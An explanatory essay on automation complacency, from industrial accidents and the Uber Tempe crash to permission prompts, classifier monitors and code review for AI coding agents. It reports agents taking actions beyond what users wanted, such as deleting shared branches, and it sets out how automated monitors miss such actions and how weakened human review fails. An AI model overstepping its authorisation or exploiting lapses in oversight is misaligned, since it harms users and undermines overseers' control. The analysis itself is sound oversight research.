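Researchers have also studied whether doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts. If the doctors did lose skill, a clinic that measures the benefit of its AI by switching it off for a week will overestimate that benefit, because its doctors now perform worse without AI than they did before it was introduced.

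## Lost checks in factories, process plants and automated driving

In some factories, people inspect parts that a robot has already checked. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people inspect circuit boards less well when a robot has inspected them first.

### Inspecting after a robot

The 42 participants were students with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They all searched the same 320 images of circuit boards, which contained 96 cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except in a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could log how much of each board a student uncovered and how long it took.

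Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 saw red marks where an industrial robot arm had supposedly found defects, and had to mark any defects it had missed. The robot's inspection was staged. The researchers had arranged for the marks to cover every defect in the first 240 images and to leave out 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like the students in Berlin who looked without taking in what they saw.

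The difference is only about one defect per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The cause is also uncertain. Cymek and colleagues were testing for social loafing, in which people make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. They cite an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that researchers found no loafing behind a moderately reliable partner, and that people may even work harder behind a poor one.

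But the prevalence effect could explain the result equally well. The lone inspectors had a defect to find in about a quarter of the images, whereas the students in the robot group had gone through 240 images without an unmarked defect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving lone inspectors boards on which defects are just as rare.

Even with less attentive inspectors, the robot and student together missed far fewer defects than either would have alone. Lone students missed about 19 of the 96 defects and the robot missed 5. Together they missed 1.7, assuming that students left the robot's correct marks in place. If the students paired with the robot had searched as well as those working alone, the pair would have missed 0.8. The lapse in attention therefore added about one missed defect in 320 images, and whether that matters depends on what the board controls.

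### The overflowing tank at Buncefield

Unlike a board inspector, who can see the board, supervisors at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, relied on instruments to know how much petrol was in a closed tank.

The official account, *Buncefield*, is by the Competent Authority, the two government agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. Petrol started to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. Nobody died, but the explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five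 days.

The tank had three alarms set at successively higher levels, but all three took their reading from the gauge and so failed when it did. An independent high-level switch, set above them and with its own sensor, should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves automatically, but it did not respond either.

The eight supervisors had come to control filling by waiting for an alarm and then acting, instead of following the level as it rose. Each used the alarms differently, and when storage space was short they sometimes let the petrol rise past the highest alarm level.

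The supervisors' working conditions encouraged them to rely on alarms, the only sign of a filling tank that they did not have to look for. The screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Staff elsewhere controlled two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline supplying Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in a week.

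The gauge was stuck for two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. If the whole flow was going into Tank 912, its contents should have risen by about 9% of capacity every hour even at the lower flow rate, so a supervisor who compared two readings could have noticed the problem. But a flat reading did not always mean a fault, because a tank could fill from a pipeline while it supplied road tankers. The supervisors were also confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the flow, but the depot did not have one of those versions.

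The supervisors knew the gauge was unreliable, so this was not simple overtrust. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and they often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They sometimes set an alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one asked for a backup switch because the gauge was getting worse. Their quick fixes kept the depot running but also hid the problem. They did not consistently log the faults, and their manager did not know how often they occurred.

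The high-level switch was useless because of a missing padlock. Its test lever had to be horizontal for the switch to work. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the lower position was meant for tanks that needed a low-level warning. The padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought it only prevented tampering and did not fit it. The manufacturer had not explained its purpose. After the switch passed a test, staff could leave the lever in the lower position, or it could drop there by itself, and the switch would be disabled.

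Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reports that a separate investigation board called for automatic overfill protection fully independent of the gauge. The switch on Tank 912 already had its own sensor, but separate equipment is not enough if the same people neglect both devices. One contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the depot's managers did not track faults in either. The switch's manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, even if nobody understands what the padlock is for.

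### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, with one operator on board to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

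The software detected the pedestrian in good time but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The table includes the times at which Volvo's own safety system would have acted. They come from a simulation, because that system was off.

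| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Uber's software first detects the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could see her in a normal scan of the road |
| 2.5 | Volvo's system would have warned the driver |
| 1.4 | Volvo's system would have started to brake |
| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an emergency but withholds braking for one second |
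| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Uber's software sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Of the safeguards Uber removed, Volvo's automatic braking has the strongest evidence that it would have made a difference. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model at the crash speed on a closed course,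 and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

Uber had deliberately limited its software's emergency braking, with a one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid a collision altogether, not just make it less severe. Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. The recorded speeds suggest that if the software had braked within its design limits as soon as it recognised the emergency, the impact would have been at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The software needed to recognise the danger sooner, and in Uber's own simulation, a version from later that year did so and braked in time.

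Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave the recording task to the driver, who could do it on a tablet, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash.

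The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. A second operator looking at a laptop could easily have missed her in that time, but would almost certainly have noticed a television show that had been playing for over half an hour. The second operator would therefore have helped more by keeping the first one attentive than by spotting the pedestrian, unless both had become used to phones in the car, much as the two pilots at Bedford got used to skipping the control check. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and made watching the road part of the second person's job.

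Uber also had a camera recording the operator, which could have revealed inattention, but supervisors seldom watched the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the company's rule against using phones. The operator in Tempe had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Nobody had reported her, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her footage.

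Reviewing old footage could have prevented the crash only if the driver had used her phone on earlier trips and Uber had acted on the footage. A live alert could have helped that night. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash. Uber later installed cameras that chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and report it to a supervisor.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television at the wheel also broke company rules, so complacency does not fully explain her behaviour. But she had little reason from experience to expect trouble. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet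 had travelled it about 50,000 times. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

### When the backup becomes the main defence

The alarms at Buncefield were supposed to catch mistakes that let the fuel in a tank rise too high, but supervisors used them to decide when to stop filling. In Tempe, the operator was supposed to catch the software's errors, but Uber's engineers relied on her as the main protection in an emergency and limited the software's braking accordingly. In both cases, people came to depend on a backup for routine protection without providing another working backup.

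This can greatly raise the risk without any visible change. In an invented example, a supervisor fails to notice an overfull tank one time in 100, the alarm fails one time in 100, and so does an automatic shut-off. If these failures are independent, one filling in a million ends in an overflow. Then the supervisor stops watching the level because the alarm has always worked, and somebody accidentally disables the shut-off. With only the alarm left, one filling in 100 ends in an overflow. For a tank filled twice a week, that is about one overflow a year instead of one in 10,000 years. Real failures are seldom independent, so the original risk would have been higher than one in a million. The depot's records would still look the same before and after the change until the alarm failed.

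A backup's failure is hard to notice because the backup is rarely needed. Supervisors noticed the sticking gauge because they used it all the time, but a disabled switch looked the same as a working one until the petrol reached it. The operator in Tempe looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and nothing happened until the final glance. Periodic testing can reveal such a failure, as long as the test leaves the backup working.

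The people responsible for one safeguard may also relax because they know about the others. The Competent Authority describes this at Buncefield, where the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. Uber's decisions had a similar flaw. Withholding the brakes for a second would be easier to defend with an attentive operator, and using only one operator would be easier to defend in a car that brakes for pedestrians by itself. Neither decision is safe without the other safeguard, so someone has to assess them together.

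### Drivers and attention reminders

Millions of ordinary drivers now do a version of the Tempe operator's job. Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. As a backup, many of these cars remind drivers to pay attention, and the reminders become more insistent if the driver does not respond.

The NTSB had already cited drivers' over-reliance on automation in crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. But crash investigations cover only trips that went wrong. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes research that followed people's everyday driving for a month. IIHS worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on two studies, one with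 a Volvo and the other a Tesla.

In the Volvo study, which Green Car Reports says had 29 volunteers, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when using the car's Pilot Assist system than without it. According to The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*, some drivers became more distracted over the four weeks, while others were more distracted from the start.

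Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) examined how drivers adapt to these safeguards over time in *Finding windows of opportunity*. CLM (2024) reports that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot learned when the reminders came and responded before the warnings escalated. Alexandra Mueller, the lead author, says in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure drivers pay more attention.

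A system that checks attention through the steering wheel cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who nudges the wheel while reading a message. A driver who reads until the reminder sounds is relying on it to know when to act, as the Buncefield supervisors relied on their alarms. As drivers learn the timing of the reminders, serious warnings should become rarer, and a manufacturer that counts only warnings could conclude that its customers have become more attentive.

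The findings come from a 2017 Volvo and a 2020 Tesla, and may not apply to newer cars with cameras that track where the driver is looking. Drivers who are distracted more often may not miss more hazards, because they may choose quiet stretches of road to pick up their phones. But they have to predict which stretches will stay quiet. The operator in Tempe looked down for 26.5 seconds on one section of road, and the car hit the pedestrian on that same section one lap later.

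## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks largely by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Coding agents often wait for a person's approval before a risky step, whereas a partly automated car keeps driving until the driver intervenes. A wrong command can delete a database within a second, so checking it afterwards may be too late.

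The usual check is a permission prompt, which shows the user the command the agent proposes to run and lets them approve or reject it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a platform for scientific computing. Agents there may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. Requiring approval to write elsewhere prevents an agent from changing, on its own, the settings that determine what it needs permission for. The platform's developers have defined an "autopilot" level without prompts but have not moved any type of action to it.

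### What a 97% approval rate means

Much of the public data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic and concerns its own agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command.

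A high approval rate alone does not show that users are inattentive, because most requests are safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only that one would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users reject about 30 in 1,000, so nearly all of their rejections would have to be for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. The rejection rate does not show whether they also rejected the dangerous request.

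The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more carefully, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. For example, a developer may prefer a different design. A person who approves a plan also hasn't checked the commands that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

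Discussing a plan with an agent does not guarantee independent judgement either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers had told the agent to favour one of two options, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, but a reviewer who is this easy to persuade may also accept a bad plan if the agent argues for it well.

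### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when testers approved it.

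The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). A classifier, a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed. Testers and the classifier evidently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less alarming.

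Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's results did not change with session length. Fatigue could explain the drop, or habit, since every earlier prompt had been harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who got through the most prompts may have been those who clicked fastest and were less careful from the start.

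Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Real developers would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

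Some developers may do so. The experiment compared the classifier with typical reviewing, not with the careful review someone might do before changing a live payment system. Its commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look much more reasonable.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic had tested the classifier on real mistakes a few months earlier. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a setting in which the classifier replaces most permission prompts. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits to project files, which developers can inspect and undo later. The classifier judges the rest, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

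The engineers tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In one incident of this kind, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it deleted branches on the shared server. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

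The test also shows how much safety Anthropic gave up to avoid interruptions. The classifier's first stage is a quick filter biased towards blocking. On its own, it missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter blocks. Adding it cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

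In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Instructing the classifier to be stricter about consent did more harm than good.

Nobody has measured how many of these 52 actions typical users would have stopped. Some were in the test only because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so attentive people can catch at least some real mistakes. The test could not include actions that nobody had ever noticed. The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in the later experiment, because the actions were different and Anthropic had changed the classifier in between.

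The classifier is more independent of the agent because it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. It is like a second nurse who calculates a dose without first hearing the first nurse's answer. When the engineers gave the classifier the withheld information, it did worse on the overreaching actions. But it was still one of Anthropic's own models, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent it checks.

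### Automated review as the default

In March, Anthropic presented this setting, called auto mode, mainly as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off every check. It said the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved each action. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that business administrators had more time to evaluate it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

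The experiment was one reason for the decision. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Sessions with manual approval may therefore have involved more systems where mistakes do serious damage, and so contained more harm even if people checked as well as the classifier.

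The case for the change holds even without that comparison, because replacing approvals given as a formality with a working classifier gives up very little oversight. If a quarter of sessions have no permission checks and people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that an agent whose user approves everything as a formality already has more autonomy than the written policy states.

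But the new default mostly affects people who had been approving actions by hand, including any who read the prompts carefully. People who had made bypass mode their default keep it unless they switch, although they have the most to gain from auto mode.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice follows from the evidence, which does not show that the classifier is better than a careful person. To follow it, users have to recognise a high-stakes task before it begins and change a setting they can usually ignore. They may miss such a task if, for example, an agent that is supposed to be working on a test copy is actually connected to the live system.

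According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that handles email and other business tasks, asks for the user's approval before it makes payments, deletes information or sends potentially sensitive messages. A separate automated check also examines each action. The agent is not allowed to trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with the user's approval. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting the number of approval requests, because people who get too many learn to approve them without thinking.

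Users also need to know which actions they are responsible for checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Even when the researchers set the Claude chatbot to require approval, an automated reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling them, such as creating an email draft. A draft does little harm, but a user who expects to see every request may assume that the agent has done nothing when no request appears.

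### Approving less and interrupting more

A user who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, using millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and other software built on its models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

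Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, watching for problems is a better use of their attention than approving actions that are nearly always harmless.

The same figures are compatible with overtrust. Experienced users may have stopped reading prompts because nothing had gone wrong, and may now notice only problems that are obvious from the screen. They still interrupt only about 9% of turns. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so users have more to follow.

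Users interrupt Claude for different reasons, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they catch. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also differ from new users in other ways, since people who had a bad experience with the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. To find out whether experienced users supervise better or just less, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's serious errors each group catches.

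Whether interrupting an agent can replace approving each of its actions probably depends on the type of error. Interrupting works well when an agent spends 20 minutes building the wrong feature, because the user has time to notice and little is lost. Interrupting is almost useless against a command that deletes data in a second. Users who stop approving individual actions therefore need another safeguard against fast, irreversible ones, even if they watch the agent closely.

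The agent's own questions provide some protection. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that misunderstands a request without detecting the mistake will not ask about it, so a user who waits for questions is in much the same position as the supervisors at Buncefield who waited for an alarm.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

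In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Users judge the safety of the agent's work while trying to finish their own, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. As users intervene less, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and in time they may also lose the skill to judge it.

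Mitchell and her co-authors also describe how this could affect the agents. Companies often train or evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, a company may end up rewarding agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval more likely. They present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have measured it.

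The Claude Code data support part of their argument. The lower catch rate after 50 prompts suggests that attention can decline within a session, but a break might restore it. Neither the experiment nor the February study tested the separate claim that people lose skill over months. The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors after their clinics introduced AI is closer to the kind of evidence needed for that claim.

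Mitchell and her co-authors dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These reasons explain why adapting is harder, but they don't show that it must fail. The move from approving steps to interrupting the agent could be a successful adaptation, at least for errors that develop slowly.

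Mitchell and her co-authors agree with Anthropic that people should face fewer prompts. They recommend human approval for decisions that need judgement and automated checks for the rest. They also argue that better software is not enough, because an organisation has to give its reviewers time, practice and a reason to object.

When automated systems monitor AI agents, little may be left for people to review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Reviewers can examine 50 cases properly, but they cannot learn from them what the automated systems missed. They would also need to check a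 sample of the work that neither system had flagged.

### Reviewing code when output doubles

At many software firms, a developer submits finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

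By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew by only half, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
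| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the percentages don't show how much the counts changed. Roughly nine times as many pull requests now had no human review. But the company's human reviewers, as a group, were also commenting on about two thirds more pull requests than before.

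Overtrust is not the only possible explanation. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and a growing amount of work. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which was a management decision rather than a lapse in reviewers' attention. A silent approval, like an unedited clinical note, can also follow careful reading.

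Some of the evidence suggests that reviewers gave AI-written code somewhat more attention when they did look at it. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the new target and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

Anthropic has the same shortage of reviewing time. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal company study, says that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. A firm in that position has to decide what its reviewers should read, because telling them to be more careful does not give them more time.

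Code quality did not obviously drop at the company studied by He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been catching few serious errors before, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it adequately. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects, serious incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, and fewer people were now reading the code.

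## Designing a check that makes people look

When an AI produces more than its team can read, the team has to choose which items people will check and design the check so that they actually look. The design covers what information the screen shows, the order of events, whether there is a second checker, and what happens if nobody does the check. The choice of items comes first, because even a well-designed screen will not help someone who has to check 400 items in a morning.

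### Choosing what to check

The keep-or-cut rule can also rank items by how often they are wrong, how likely the checker is to notice, and how much harm an error does after any recovery. An action that nobody can undo ranks high because no recovery reduces the harm. A reviewer who has an hour a day and needs three minutes to check an item carefully can check 20 items. The team should give her the top 20 and leave the rest to software or unchecked, instead of asking her for 200 checks of 18 seconds each. A short queue may also keep her alert. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already been through many prompts caught fewer of the dangerous commands.

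Many teams use the AI's confidence to decide which items people see. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave its most common verdict. They sent a sentence to people if that share was 62% or less, which selected 15% of the sentences. Judging by the accuracy figures, those sentences contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors, or nearly half. No one checked the other 125, which were in sentences where the AI was confident.

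The AI's confidence is therefore useful for deciding how to use spare checking time, but it is a poor guard against disasters. A person should check any item where an error would be severe and irreversible, however sure the AI is. Any time left can go to items from the less serious categories on which the AI has low confidence.

Selecting which items to check can fail in two ways. First, people can avoid a fixed threshold by staying below it. A fraudster who learns that the firm checks invoices over €10,000 will send two for €6,000. Second, if the AI assigns the categories, one mistake can both create an error and hide it. An AI that misreads a payment to a new bank account as a routine bill will also put it in the queue that nobody checks. The rules should therefore use facts that the AI does not supply, such as whether the account number matches the one used for the last payment.

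### What to show and what to hide

A checker who sees the AI's verdict can save time by copying it. Hiding the verdict prevents this but also withholds advice that is usually good. To measure this trade-off, Jain and colleagues took the sentences their AI was unsure about and showed separate groups of raters different parts of its output.

When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, raters who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the AI had judged a sentence wrongly, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is no real difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments from the AI avoided that harm but didn't help when the AI was right, so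 raters may have ignored both arguments.

The passages probably helped because people could judge them without being told what to conclude. They could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. When raters saw evidence alone on the sentences assigned to people, combined accuracy across all sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than working alone. Their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, through practice or perhaps because weaker raters had left. A layout that helps new staff can hinder them a few months later, so the team has to compare layouts again as people gain experience.

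### Answering before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

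The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

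The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people using them still did much worse than people without an AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer works better than a 30-second delay.

Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with cognitive forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, so it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. If the same differences held for an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would cause about 13 new mistakes for every one it prevented. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests reserving forcing for cases where following bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice.

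People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them do better on cases the AI got wrong. A team that chooses its software by user ratings will therefore tend to avoid forcing. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. This difference was clear for the complete answer, including the replacement, but the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the main source of carbohydrate (21 percentage points for people who enjoy such thinking and 17 for the others).

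Answering first did not help in the 2026 trial with heart sounds, where doctors often gave up correct answers. This may be because a faint heart murmur leaves room for doubt, especially when the AI comes with an impressive accuracy figure, whereas anyone who looks at the plate can see the rice that the AI missed.

A first answer catches an error only if the person gets it right alone and then keeps it after seeing the AI's answer, so the catch rate is roughly the product of those two probabilities. In the meal study, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without an AI and 27% with forcing, as if they kept a little over half of their right answers after seeing the AI's. With ordinary explanations, it was as if they kept about a sixth. Forcing should therefore work best when the evidence settles the question for anyone who looks, and should do little when the reviewer could not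 have found the answer alone.

The second probability does not have to depend on the checker's willingness to contradict the AI. The software can lock the first answer and send any disagreement to another person or to a further test, so that nobody resolves it by deferring to the AI. Each disagreement adds work. If the AI is wrong on 2% of items and the checker on 10%, they will disagree on up to 12%, mostly because of the checker's mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest another reason to accept the extra work, which is that regularly answering without AI may help doctors keep their skills.

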